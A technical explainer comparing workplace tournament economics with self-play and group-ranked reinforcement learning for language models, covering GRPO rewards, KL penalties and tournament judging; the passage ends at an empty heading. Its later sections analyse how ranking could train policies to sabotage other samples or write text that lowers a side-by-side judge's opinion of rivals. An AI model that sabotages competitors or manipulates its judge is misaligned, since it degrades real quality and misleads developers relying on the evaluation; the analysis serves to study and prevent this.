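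The standard way to find a minimax winner is to have two learners play each other for many rounds. Each uses a no-regret algorithm, so over time its average result comes close to that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The average of each learner's strategies then approaches an equilibrium. For language models, this would mean holding two large models in memory and training them against each other, which is often unstable.

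The proof that one learner is enough goes step by step:

1. Start both learners with the same strategy and give them the same algorithm.
2. By antisymmetry, the payoff to the second learner from any strategy against the first equals the payoff to the first from that strategy against the second.
3. Both learners therefore receive the same feedback and make the same update, so they have the same strategy in the next round too.
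4. The argument repeats for every later round, so the second learner is always a duplicate and the software can drop it.

If the algorithm uses random numbers, the two learners can share them and the argument still works.

Because a policy ties with itself, the remaining learner's result in every round is exactly zero. Its regret after T rounds is therefore what the best fixed strategy would have earned in its place. This equals T times the margin by which that strategy beats the average of the learner's strategies. Since regret grows more slowly than T, the margin shrinks towards zero, and eventually no challenger can do much better than tie with the average. With standard algorithms, halving the margin takes about four times as many rounds. Swamy and colleagues show that it takes only about twice as many when one response clearly beats the rest.

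Circular preferences show why the theorem is about the average of the strategies. In one of the paper's examples, the judges prefer a to c, c to d, and d to a. No score can represent this, because a would have to score higher than itself. The minimax winner gives each of the three a probability of one third. A challenger that always plays one of them wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third. A fourth option, b, cannot beat this mix either.

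If the margins are unequal, so are the shares. In another example, the judges prefer a to b 70% of the time, always prefer b to c, and always prefer c to a. The minimax winner gives a and b 5/12 each, and c 1/6. Each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so c gets the smallest share because a and b are the most evenly matched pair, even though c always beats a. A conventional reward model would give b the highest score, and a policy that always answered b would lose to option a 70% of the time.

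Swamy and colleagues tested the method on several three-way cycles like this one. Their single learner's choices, averaged over training, came very close to the minimax winner. A policy trained on a reward model's scores typically settled on one option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with a judge that compared where it ended up. Each direction from the starting point lost to directions a little further round, and the robot swept out full circles during training. The solution spreads the robot evenly over all directions, so the robot's position at any one time was a poor guide to that solution.

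The theorem is about the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers generally want to release one model. Averaging a thousand saved policies means mixing their probabilities, which is different from averaging their parameters. In practice, Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns whichever saved policy does best on validation data. Wu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their method of training language models, which also concerns the average over rounds. Some no-regret algorithms have guarantees about the final policy, and these would close the gap in theory.

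Self-play of this kind has nevertheless become popular. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts it with earlier methods that tried to solve for the equilibrium more directly and could be hard to stabilise. A more recent extension reintroduces other opponents, including past versions of the policy.

### Why a policy's record against itself cannot show progress

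A policy always ties with itself, so its win rate against itself doesn't show whether training is working. In each round, the update that Wu and colleagues start from multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × w), where w is the response's win rate against the current policy and η sets the size of the step, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With the good and bad responses from before and η = 1, the odds of a good response rise by a factor of about 1.65 in every round, even though the policy still ties with itself.

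| Round | Share of good responses | Policy against itself | Good response against the current policy | Policy against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 51% | 84% |

The policy goes from producing mostly bad responses to almost entirely good ones, but its win rate against itself stays the same. The good response's win rate falls from 85% to 51%, although the response has not changed, because it is increasingly compared with other good responses. Someone who tracked only this second win rate might conclude that training was failing.

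A policy that was getting worse would also tie with itself. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes how a policy can degenerate when the judge confidently picks a winner between two responses that mean the same thing and training fits that noise. The paper's remedy adds a check on meaning to the judge's verdicts and provably keeps the contest constant-sum, so the policy ties with itself with or without it.

Comparing the policy with an earlier version is more informative, as the last column shows, but it has limits. In the example, no policy can beat the starting policy more than 85% of the time, so the measure flattens out as training goes on. The measure can also be misleading when preferences are circular, because a policy that cycles through the same behaviors beats the version just before it every time.

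A fixed opponent from outside the training gives a steadier measure. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Their method raised a small Mistral model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, by more than 11 percentage points to 28.53%.

Tournaments with more than two entrants have the same problem in a less obvious form. Yang and colleagues, who used Tournament-GRPO to train a model to write research reports, warn about it. For each question, the policy searches the web and writes eight reports. The software pairs them at random, and a larger model picks the better report in each pair using a list of criteria for that question. Winners advance until one report is left, and each win earns a point. The software repeats the knockout M times with new pairings, then rescales the points so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It adds 1 for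 correct formatting and passes the total to GRPO. In an alternative design, the larger model compares four reports at once and two advance.

A knockout among eight reports always has seven matches, so it awards seven points however good the reports are. With a single knockout, the rescaled rewards always average 0.29. With several, the average can change, but it depends only on how evenly the wins are spread across the reports. All eight reports can earn the formatting reward at once, however, so the total reward can rise just because the model has learned the format. Yang and colleagues say that the curve of tournament rewards is not a reliable indicator of convergence, because the set of reports behind each comparison keeps changing. They used it only to check that the reward calculation was working normally, and measured progress on a separate test, Deep Research Bench.

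All the runs in the main comparison started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 32.1 before training, and used the same training data and judge. They differed only in how they turned judgments into rewards. Some baselines marked each report separately, either with one overall mark or with one for each criterion. Another compared all 28 pairs of reports and used each report's win rate as its reward. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that standardises different rewards separately.

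| How reports earned rewards | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Mark for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Mark for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All 28 pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
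| Knockout in pairs, M = 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Groups of four, M = 1 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Groups of four, M = 2 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Groups of four, M = 3 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Groups of four, M = 4 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Groups of four, M = 8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, comparing the best tournament with the all-pairs method. But GDPO was slightly stronger than the all-pairs method at that stage, so the gain is 4.38. More importantly, the tournament score of 55.1 is the best of ten settings, each with a single training run. The ten average 51.8 at step 1,100, only about a point above the two best baselines, and four of them finished below the all-pairs method.

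The results also show no steady benefit from more repeats. Groups of four with eight repeats had the lowest score of the ten at step 600 and the highest at step 1,100. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, which is possible but hard to distinguish from chance with one run per setting. The knockout with three repeats went the other way, from first place to a loss of 4.5 points. The points awarded were exactly 21 for every eight reports at both stages, so the total could not have shown the decline.

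The judge that supplied the training rewards also marked these tests, which could favour models that had learned what it rewarded. Yang and colleagues therefore had a different model mark the versions from step 600. Four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, ahead of every baseline, the best of which was the all-pairs method at 35.5. On a separate set of medical questions the lead was much smaller. The knockout with two repeats scored 52.5 and the all-pairs method 51.7, while knockouts with one, three and four repeats scored slightly below the all-pairs method. The case for the tournament is stronger on efficiency. A knockout with three repeats needs 21 judgments per question and took 68 hours to train, compared with 28 judgments and 89 hours for the all-pairs method.

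## Effort without a private cost

A policy that competes with a frozen copy of itself, unlike a worker, has no cost of effort to limit it. Economists' predictions about prizes, entry, risk and shirking all depend on that cost, and most of them change or disappear without it.

### Why the worker's cost matters

If effort had no cost, the worker's payoff would rise with every extra unit of effort as long as the winning prize was larger than the losing one. The worker would therefore try as hard as possible, whether the gap between the prizes was 1 or 100. A larger gap draws out more effort only if effort has a cost.

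The cost must also fall on the person who chooses the effort. If the firm in the earlier example repaid half of each worker's cost, equilibrium effort would double from 0.28 to 0.56, just as if it had doubled the prize gap. If the firm repaid all of it, effort would again be free. A firm can't repay effort it can't observe. Where it can observe effort cheaply and reliably, Lazear and Rosen recommend paying for it directly instead of running a contest.

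A policy trained without a KL penalty resembles the worker with free effort. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the training objective then has only a degenerate optimum, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. The size of the reward gap affects how fast training moves towards this optimum but not where it is. In plain gradient ascent, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. Real training runs stop before reaching the optimum only because the developer ends them.

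A long chain of reasoning uses chips, electricity and time, which the developer pays for during training and the developer or the user pays for later. These expenses affect the update only if the developer subtracts them from the reward.

### Prize gap, prize level and entry

A KL penalty restores much of the prize gap's effect. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues show that the best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to β. Suppose a good response earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and the reference policy gives the good one 30% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy gives it 54% of the time. Doubling the reward for a good response or halving β raises that to 76%. The effort of Lazear and Rosen's workers also depends on a ratio, that of the prizes to the cost of effort, so multiplying both by ten leaves their effort unchanged.

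GRPO weakens this link because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun note that the advantages stay the same when a constant is added to the rewards or the rewards are multiplied by a positive number. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two groups of three responses, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gap in quality is ten times as large in the first group, but both groups receive advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. When the researchers replaced the division with multiplication by a fixed factor, their model improved faster and reached higher rewards.

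In a group of eight, a response that scores slightly above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a complete success among seven complete failures, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems. Doubling the prize to make the model "try harder" would therefore not change the advantage.

The prize gap, which is the difference between the advantages of a pass and a fail, depends instead on the group's mix of results. It is 2 if four of eight responses pass a test and about 3 if only one passes. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that GRPO weights a small rise in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, gives every such rise the same weight.

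The level of the prizes can determine whether a worker competes, but the level of the rewards has no such effect in training. The worker who could win 1 or 0 expected a payoff of 0.46 after effort. If the firm lowers both prizes by 0.5, the gap between them and the equilibrium effort stay the same, but the expected payoff falls to −0.04, so the worker does better to stay out. In training, subtracting 0.5 from every reward also lowers the group's average by 0.5, so every advantage stays the same. No sample can stay out, because the software draws a fixed number and the judge sees them all.

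A refusal is also a response, with a probability and a reward, so a model that declines to answer is still competing. Adding 0.5 to every reward, including the reward for refusing, changes nothing. Adding 0.5 only to the rewards for real attempts makes refusals rarer, because it widens the prize gap between attempting and refusing.

Firms also have to deal with workers choosing which contest to enter, a problem that doesn't arise in training. Lazear and Rosen show that if only the workers know how able they are, the less able will want to join the firms designed for the more able, because any given level of effort earns more there. These mixed contests usually lead one type of worker to put in too much effort and the other too little. Firms therefore use credentials and past performance to sort applicants. A policy can't choose easier prompts or prompts with higher rewards, because the developer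 decides which ones it sees.

### Risk and shirking

Many people would rather have a certain income than a gamble with the same average. Lazear and Rosen calculate how this preference affects effort in an example where the efficient level is 1. For a worker with a modest outside income, the best contest produces an effort of 0.94 when the variance of luck is 1, and 0.57 when it is 12. A piece rate produces 0.98 and 0.81. Effort falls further in the contest because contest pay is usually well above or well below the average.

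The basic policy gradient optimizes average reward. A response that always gets a reward of 0.5 and one that gets 1 or 0 with equal chance are reinforced equally on average, although the second makes the updates noisier. Training is therefore risk-neutral unless the developer adds risk aversion.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add risk aversion by replacing the average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. If one response has an even chance against every opponent, and another always beats half of them and always loses to the rest, both win 50% of the time. But when the measure is the average over the worst half of opponents, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores zero. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single model playing itself can still find the equilibrium under such measures. In their experiments,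 safety improved without a statistically significant loss in the average win rate. Unlike a worker, who already has some aversion to risk, the model has an aversion whose strength and scope the developer chooses.

Shirking depends even more directly on a private cost. A worker who slacks off is less likely to win but saves effort. If the supervisor can't tell careful work from careless work, the worker gains by being careless. A policy saves no effort by being careless, so when the judge scores careful and careless responses equally, training neither favours the careless ones nor removes them. A model may still give careless answers because they were common in the text it learned from or because the judge scores them higher.

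### Charging for tokens

The closest thing to effort in a language model is probably the amount of text it writes before it answers. Developers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they can reduce the reward slightly for each one.

For example, suppose a win is worth 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001. A response with 2,000 extra tokens then loses 0.2, so training favours it over the shorter version only if the extra text raises its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Length should grow until the gain from a little more text equals the penalty for it. This is Lazear and Rosen's condition with length in place of effort. Shirking also returns, because a response that skips a check incurs a smaller penalty, and training will favour it if the judge doesn't notice the omission.

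Nobody feels this cost, though, because losing reward does not make a sample worse off. The developer creates the cost and can remove it before the next run.

The effect of a length penalty under GRPO also depends on the other rewards in the group. Suppose four correct answers each earn 1, minus length penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. They differ only in length, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages run from 1.34 for the shortest to −1.34 for the longest. If the two longer answers are instead wrong and earn 0 before the penalty, the advantages become 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. The two shortest answers differ by 0.01 in reward in both groups, but their advantages differ by 0.89 in the first and only 0.02 in the second. A penalty that looks small next to the reward for a correct answer can therefore dominate training on prompts the model has already mastered.

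GRPO can even reward length by accident. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that averaging the update over a response's tokens dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers. An advantage of −1 is −0.01 per token when spread over 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when spread over 1,000. Under the same rule, a worker would lose less from a failed project the longer they spent on it.

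### The KL penalty as a cost

The KL penalty is the other candidate. It resembles a cost of effort because it grows faster the further the policy moves from the reference policy, and because it lets training settle before the policy reaches an extreme.

The divergence penalty depends on how unfamiliar a response is, which is different from how difficult it is. Raising a response's probability from 30% to 50% produces a divergence of about 0.09, while raising another's from 0.1% to 50% produces about 2.8, roughly thirty times as much. The second response may be harder to write, or it may just be in an unusual style. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and that it takes no account of which answers are correct.

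Some software does penalise each sample separately. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes how proximal policy optimisation (PPO) includes the penalty in the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it as a separate term. In PPO, a sample's penalty is β times the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The penalty is negative for a response that has become rarer, so that response receives a bonus, whereas workers are not paid for a kind of effort because it has become less common. The average penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative, but the penalty on a single sample depends on the whole training history.

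Developers can also omit this cost, as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly does and Gao and colleagues did. Tang, Yoon and colleagues observe in *RSPO* (2026) that most self-play methods for language models have no explicit penalty of this kind.

Tang and colleagues also show that the penalty can improve performance. Adding the best-tuned penalties to Wu and colleagues' self-play method raised the small Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5% to 35.4%. A stronger Gemma model improved only from 50.5% to 51.8%. The penalty probably helps because the judge is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, which is also why developers adopted the penalty. For a firm, by contrast, workers' cost of effort is purely a loss, because the firm has to pay them enough to make up for it.

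The form of the penalty also matters a great deal. Vojnovic and Yun show that where GRPO settles, its penalty acts like the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the ordinary KL formula. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference policy gives the better one once in a million tries, the judge is perfect and β is 0.1. With groups of two, GRPO's stable policy gives the better answer 90% of the time. With the ordinary KL penalty and the same β, the figure is only about 2%. Training would have to sample the rare answer first. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also multiplies the effective β by the spread of the scores, so the penalty weakens as the responses become more alike.

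### Where a penalised policy settles

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference and each incurs an ordinary KL penalty. The game also adds each side's penalty to the other's payoff, which keeps the total payoff constant. A worker gets no such credit for a rival's exhaustion, but the credit doesn't affect either side's choices. The paper proves that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides use the same policy.

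Vojnovic and Yun give a formula for it. The trained policy's probability for a response is proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(win rate against the trained policy / β)

The win rate on the right side of the formula depends on the policy on the left, so the formula describes the equilibrium but does not yet solve for it. The next steps are a new calculation that starts from this published formula and also assumes that the better response always wins and exact ties never occur.

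Let u be a response's quantile in the reference policy, the share of reference responses that are worse. Let G(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses that fall below the same quality. Because the better response always wins, G(u) is also the response's win rate against the trained policy. Reference responses are spread evenly over u, so the formula becomes

G′(u) = exp(G(u)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing both sides by exp(G(u)/β) and integrating from 0 gives

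β(1 − exp(−G(u)/β)) = u/Z

All responses lie below u = 1, so G(1) = 1, which makes 1/Z equal to β(1 − e^(−1/β)). Substituting this and solving for G gives

G(u) = −β ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−1/β)))

If the opponent is instead always the reference policy, a response's win rate is u, however much the trained policy improves. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre use this quantile as their reward and show that the constant Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1). The trained policy's share below u is therefore (e^(u/β) − 1)/(e^(1/β) − 1). They describe β of 0.1 or less as the useful range, so the table uses 0.1.

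| | Reference policy | Trained against the reference | Trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the reference's top 1% | 1% | 9.5% | 54% |
| Share in its top 10% | 10% | 63% | 77% |
| Share in its bottom half | 50% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Self-comparison produces far more outstanding responses than comparison with a reference opponent, but also about ten times as many from the bottom half. A reference opponent is too weak to separate very good responses from one another. A response at the 99th percentile beats it 99% of the time and the best response beats it every time, a gap of one percentage point that makes the best response only about 1.1 times as favoured as the other. When the opponents come from the trained policy, more than half of them are better than the 99th percentile,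 so a response at that level wins only 46% of the time. The gap grows to 54 points, which makes the best response about 220 times as favoured.

The effect reverses for low-quality responses. Against a reference opponent, the median reference response wins half the time and the worst never wins, so training separates them sharply. Against the trained policy, the median response wins only 7% of the time and the worst still never wins, so their win rates are nearly equal. The average win rate under self-comparison is also exactly 50%, so a bad response can fall at most 50 percentage points below average, compared with 90 against the reference.

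The policy trained by self-comparison beats the other trained policy about 71% of the time, although both beat the reference equally often. The formulas imply that their win rates against the reference are equal for every β, so testing them only against this starting model would not reveal the difference.

These figures are sensitive to β and to the judge's accuracy. With β = 1, the penalty is so strong that the opponent hardly matters, and the shares in the top 1% are 1.7% and 1.6%. If the judge picks the better response only 70% of the time, whatever the margin, the share in the top 1% under self-comparison with β = 0.1 falls from 54% to 11%. Judge error shrinks the differences in win rates and so has the same effect as a higher β, much as extra luck reduces effort in Lazear and Rosen's contest.

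### A rival or a fixed standard

Replacing the rival with a fixed standard, as Lazear and Rosen propose, changes the prize gap needed to produce the same effort. In the earlier example, a rival and a prize gap of 1 produce an effort of 0.28. If the firm instead pays the winning prize to anyone whose output exceeds 0.28, only one person's luck affects the result, so a close finish is more likely and extra effort matters more. A prize gap of about 0.71 then produces the same effort. Lazear and Rosen add that workers who dislike risk may prefer the standard for the same reason, unless shared disturbances are large.

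Without a penalty, the choice of opponent can matter even less in training. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that if the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of explaining preferences by a consistent score, the same policy is best against every opponent. The penalty makes the choice matter because it keeps the policy short of that optimum, and the opponent determines which differences in quality justify a larger penalty.

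A smaller prize gap made up the difference for the firm, but changing β cannot do so here. If β falls to about 0.013, a policy trained against the reference also puts 54% of its responses in the top 1%. But it then puts less than one in a quadrillion in the bottom half, compared with 7% under self-comparison. The firm could adjust the prize gap to match the level of effort because effort is a single number, whereas β would have to match an entire distribution.

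Adjusting the whole prize schedule does work. If the developer rewards each response with G(u) instead of u, ordinary training with the same KL penalty leads to the self-comparison policy, although the opponent never changes. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues prove a related result for training that rewards the best of several attempts, showing that suitably transforming each response's own reward leads to exactly the same policy. With β = 0.1, the reward would be 0.07 for a median response, 0.23 at the 90th percentile, 0.46 at the 99th and 1 for the best. More than half of the rise is in the top 1%, so the developer would need a very large number of reference responses to each prompt to know what reward a good answer should get.

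## Sabotage and other wasteful ways to win

In a contest that pays by rank, making a rival do worse is as useful as doing better. Lazear and Rosen's model leaves this out, but real workers can withhold information, pass on bad advice or damage a colleague's tools, and a larger prize gives them more reason to do so. For samples from one policy, the size of the prize matters less than whether one sample can affect another.

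### Why firms narrow the prize gap

*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that some narrowing of pay is efficient among workers whom the firm compares with each other. When pay depends on such comparisons, a wide gap also rewards behaviour that hurts the firm. Personnel managers often say that similar salaries keep the peace among staff, but Lazear points out that this is far from obvious, because the better workers may resent earning no more than the others.

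The two-worker model needs only one more term to show this. Let s_j be the amount by which worker j lowers k's output, at a cost D(s_j) to j. Worker j's own output is then

q_j = μ_j − s_k + ε_j

and j's lead, apart from luck, is (μ_j + s_j) − (μ_k + s_k). A unit of sabotage raises j's chance of winning by exactly as much as a unit of effort, so each worker increases both until

C′(μ) = D′(s) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

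In the earlier numerical example, effort cost μ²/2 and a prize gap of 1 produced an effort of 0.28. Suppose doing s of damage costs a worker s². Each worker also does 0.14 of damage, which halves average output to 0.14. Doubling the gap doubles both effort and damage. If a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm and we count the costs of effort and sabotage, the best prize gap falls from about 3.5 to about 1.2.

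A narrower gap also weakens the incentive to work, so firms look for other remedies. The survey *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) lists several, including heavier penalties, hiding who is in the lead, and Lazear's suggestion of placing rivals in different locations. It also describes evidence from Spanish football. When a win became worth three points instead of two, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and they committed more fouls.

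### An experiment with students

Saboteurs hide what they do, so field data are scarce. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, had 336 students play a version of the contest for money. In the main design, each group had one principal and three agents, who stayed together for 30 rounds. The principal chose how much to pay in total and how far the winner's prize would exceed each loser's, from 0 to 192 points. Each agent then chose effort e between 0 and 100 and sabotage s between 0 and 50. Effort cost e²/70 and sabotage s²/20. Each unit of sabotage lowered the output of each of the other two agents by one unit, and luck raised or lowered each agent's output by up to 60.

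For purely selfish players, the theory predicts effort equal to 7/24 of the prize gap and sabotage equal to 1/12 of it. At the largest gap, these are 56 and 16. Since each agent has two saboteurs, average output is only 56 − 32 = 24, so sabotage cancels more than half of the effort.

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, though by less than the theory predicts. Each extra point in the gap raised effort by 0.11 instead of the predicted 0.29, and sabotage by 0.041 instead of 0.083. The extra sabotage from two rivals cancelled about three-quarters of the extra effort.

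| Setting | Average effort | Average sabotage | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, fixed wages | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Neutral wording, unequal prizes | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Neutral wording, all contracts | 34.3 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Instructions use the word "sabotage" | 35.0 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| All four players can exchange messages | 43.6 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

The theory does not explain some of this behaviour. The students worked and did damage even under fixed wages, when neither could earn them anything. They did less damage when the instructions called it sabotage. Higher total pay led them to work harder but did not reduce sabotage. When groups could talk, they often agreed on high fixed wages in return for good work, but the benefits of talking disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

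Principals seemed to understand the problem. They chose unequal prizes about 59% of the time in the neutral setting, but about 85% in a version without sabotage.

### Workers who avoid the bigger prize

Workers may see the danger too. *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) tested whether they do with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. Groups of three had three minutes to pack tomatoes into baskets, and the score was the number packed multiplied by a quality rating. Each of the three main pay schemes split 1,400 rupees among the group. The small-gap scheme paid the winner 600 and the others 400 each, the medium-gap scheme paid 800 and 300, and the large-gap scheme paid 1,000 and 200. Each packer worked under two schemes and then chose one of them for a final round.

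In some sessions an outside expert judged the baskets. In others the three packers judged each other, so they could undercount the tomatoes or give an unfairly low rating. The expert secretly judged those baskets too, so Dugar and Kamei could measure the sabotage.

| Schemes on offer | Chose the more equal one, expert judging | Chose the more equal one, peers judging |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium gap | 1% | 43% |
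| Small or large gap | 0% | 91% |
| Medium or large gap | 0% | 77% |

The packers evidently did not mind inequality or competition as such. The ratings from the sessions with a choice between the small and large gaps show why they were cautious. Peers rated quality about 6 points out of 100 lower than the expert did under the small gap, and about 20 points lower under the large one. This suggests sabotage, because an honest difference of opinion would not grow with the prize. When the expert judged, the larger gap raised the average score from 73 to 87. When peers judged, the expert's private marks rose only from 72 to 74, which could be chance.

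In a further test, packers judged by their peers still avoided the large-gap scheme, even though it paid each group 1,750 rupees in total and the small-gap scheme paid only 1,050.

### Means, gain and selection

A contest produces sabotage only if three conditions hold. One contestant must be able to lower another's performance or the judge's opinion of it, doing so must get the saboteur a better result, and some process must turn that gain into more sabotage. That process is usually foresight among workers and the policy update in training.

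In ordinary group training, one sample cannot weaken another's answer. The software draws each sample from the prompt alone, and a judge that scores each one separately never receives two together. This is an extreme form of Lazear's advice about separate locations. Even a very large reward for winning therefore cannot teach the policy to sabotage its other samples.

This also makes it less alarming that GRPO gives some weight to lowering groupmates' rewards, as Gao and colleagues found. If the developer ranks separately scored samples, a better response lowers its groupmates' ranks and therefore their rewards. But it doesn't make their answers worse, and it can lower their ranks only by scoring higher, which would count as healthy competition in a firm.

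The update treats the other sample as fixed, as it did when a policy learned from ties with itself, so it does not count harm to that sample as a loss. Shared parameters are therefore not a second safeguard against sabotage, even though a policy that harms its own samples harms itself.

### A contest that makes both sides worse

Suppose two samples work in the same environment, where each can interfere with the other. Without sabotage, each produces work of quality 10. A sample that sabotages the other lowers its own quality by 1 point, because it has less time for the task, and lowers the other's by 3. Each cell gives the first sample's quality and then the second's.

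| | Second refrains | Second sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| First refrains | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
| First sabotages | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

A sample that sabotages always ends up with lower quality than if it had refrained, 9 instead of 10 or 6 instead of 7. But a lone saboteur wins by 9 to 7. If the two copies of the policy sabotage with probabilities p and q, the first copy's win rate is

½ + (p − q)/2

This is the same formula as in the earlier example with a good and a bad response, with sabotage in place of the good response. Training therefore makes sabotage more common. When both copies sabotage with probability p, average quality is 10 − 4p, so the update that improved the policy in the earlier example now makes it worse.

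The next table uses the earlier multiplicative update with η = 1 and a policy that begins by sabotaging 1% of the time.

| Round | Share of samples that sabotage | Average quality | Win rate against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.96 | 50% |
| 5 | 11% | 9.56 | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.60 | 50% |
| 15 | 95% | 6.21 | 50% |
| 20 | over 99% | 6.02 | 50% |

Even a comparison with the starting policy would be misleading here, because the trained policy sabotages more and so beats it almost every time. Only an absolute measure of quality shows that the policy has become worse.

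This result does not require ranking. If the software uses scores and subtracts the group's average, sabotage in a pair lowers the author's score by 1 and the average by 2, so the author's advantage rises by 1. Lambert's guarantee about baselines does not hold here because the baseline depends on the response being scored.

The effect of sabotage also depends on the size of the group. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, sabotaging one groupmate in a group of N changes the saboteur's advantage by −1 + 4/N. That is a gain of one point in a pair, no change in a group of four and a loss of half a point in a group of eight. Economists make the same prediction. As Chowdhury and Gürtler explain, damaging one rival also helps every other contestant, so the saboteur's share of the benefit shrinks as the contest grows.

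But if one act takes 3 points from every groupmate, the change is 2 − 2/N. This is positive for any group of two or more and rises with N, so large groups give no protection. The result fits an earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, in which sabotage hit all opponents and the number of contestants made no difference.

### Paying for the total

The developer can remove the gain from sabotage by rewarding each sample for the total quality of both. The total is 20 if neither sabotages, 16 if one does and 12 if both do. Sabotage now lowers a sample's own reward by 4, whatever the other sample does, so training discourages it.

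The software has to compare these totals across several pairs, because both samples in a pair have the same reward and subtracting the pair's average leaves nothing to learn from. Sharing also makes credit less accurate, since a victim gets the same reward as its saboteur. A less drastic solution is to score each sample alone and subtract a baseline computed only from the prompt, which the second model in PPO can provide. Sabotage then lowers the saboteur's reward by 1 point, with no gain to offset the loss.

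Economists have proposed equal rewards for human teams as well. In *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010) consider teams whose members may sabotage each other to make the owner adopt a pay structure that suits them better. If the owner commits to paying everyone the same, members no longer have that motive, even when some contribute more than others.

The total must include everyone who can be harmed. If two samples in a group of eight share their rewards and compete with the other six, each may have more to gain from harming one of the six than it would without sharing, because the harm can benefit both partners.

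Lazear's remedy, a smaller prize gap, only partly carries over. Without a KL penalty, a smaller gap slows the spread of sabotage but does not change its final level. With the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1 and a reference policy that sabotages 1% of the time, the policy settles at 60% sabotage. Halving the value of a win reduces this to 11%, but it also weakens the incentive to do good work, as it does in a firm. In the earlier example where the reference policy gave good responses 30% of the time, the same change would reduce their final share from 98% to 84%. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation after the value of a win is reduced, the division cancels the reduction.

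### Where one sample can reach another

Some training methods do let samples sabotage each other, for example by having several act at the same time in a shared environment, such as the same files, market or game. One sample can then use up or spoil something that another needs. Developers can avoid this by giving each sample its own copy of the environment, unless they want to teach interaction.

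The other case is a judge that reads several responses together. A response may then affect how the judge assesses the others. The policy does not need to see the other responses when it writes, since text that tends to lower the judge's opinion of whatever appears beside it would work against any rival. *ArenaRL* and Tournament-GRPO both use judges that compare responses side by side. *ArenaRL* shows each pair in both orders, which corrects for position bias but not for this effect, because the judge sees the same text both times. Scoring each response alone would prevent this, but it would also give up the more reliable comparisons that were the reason for using a tournament.

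There appears to be no direct evidence so far that samples ranked against each other in training have learned to sabotage one another. The closest case comes from games between separate policies. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) analyses a common method in which one player is trained to minimise the other's reward. In a cooperative game, that player ruins the game whatever its partner does, even against its own interest in the game. A policy can therefore learn sabotage through training, but developers using that method explicitly train for harm, whereas in group training it would be a by-product of ranking.

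### What finished models do when they can sabotage

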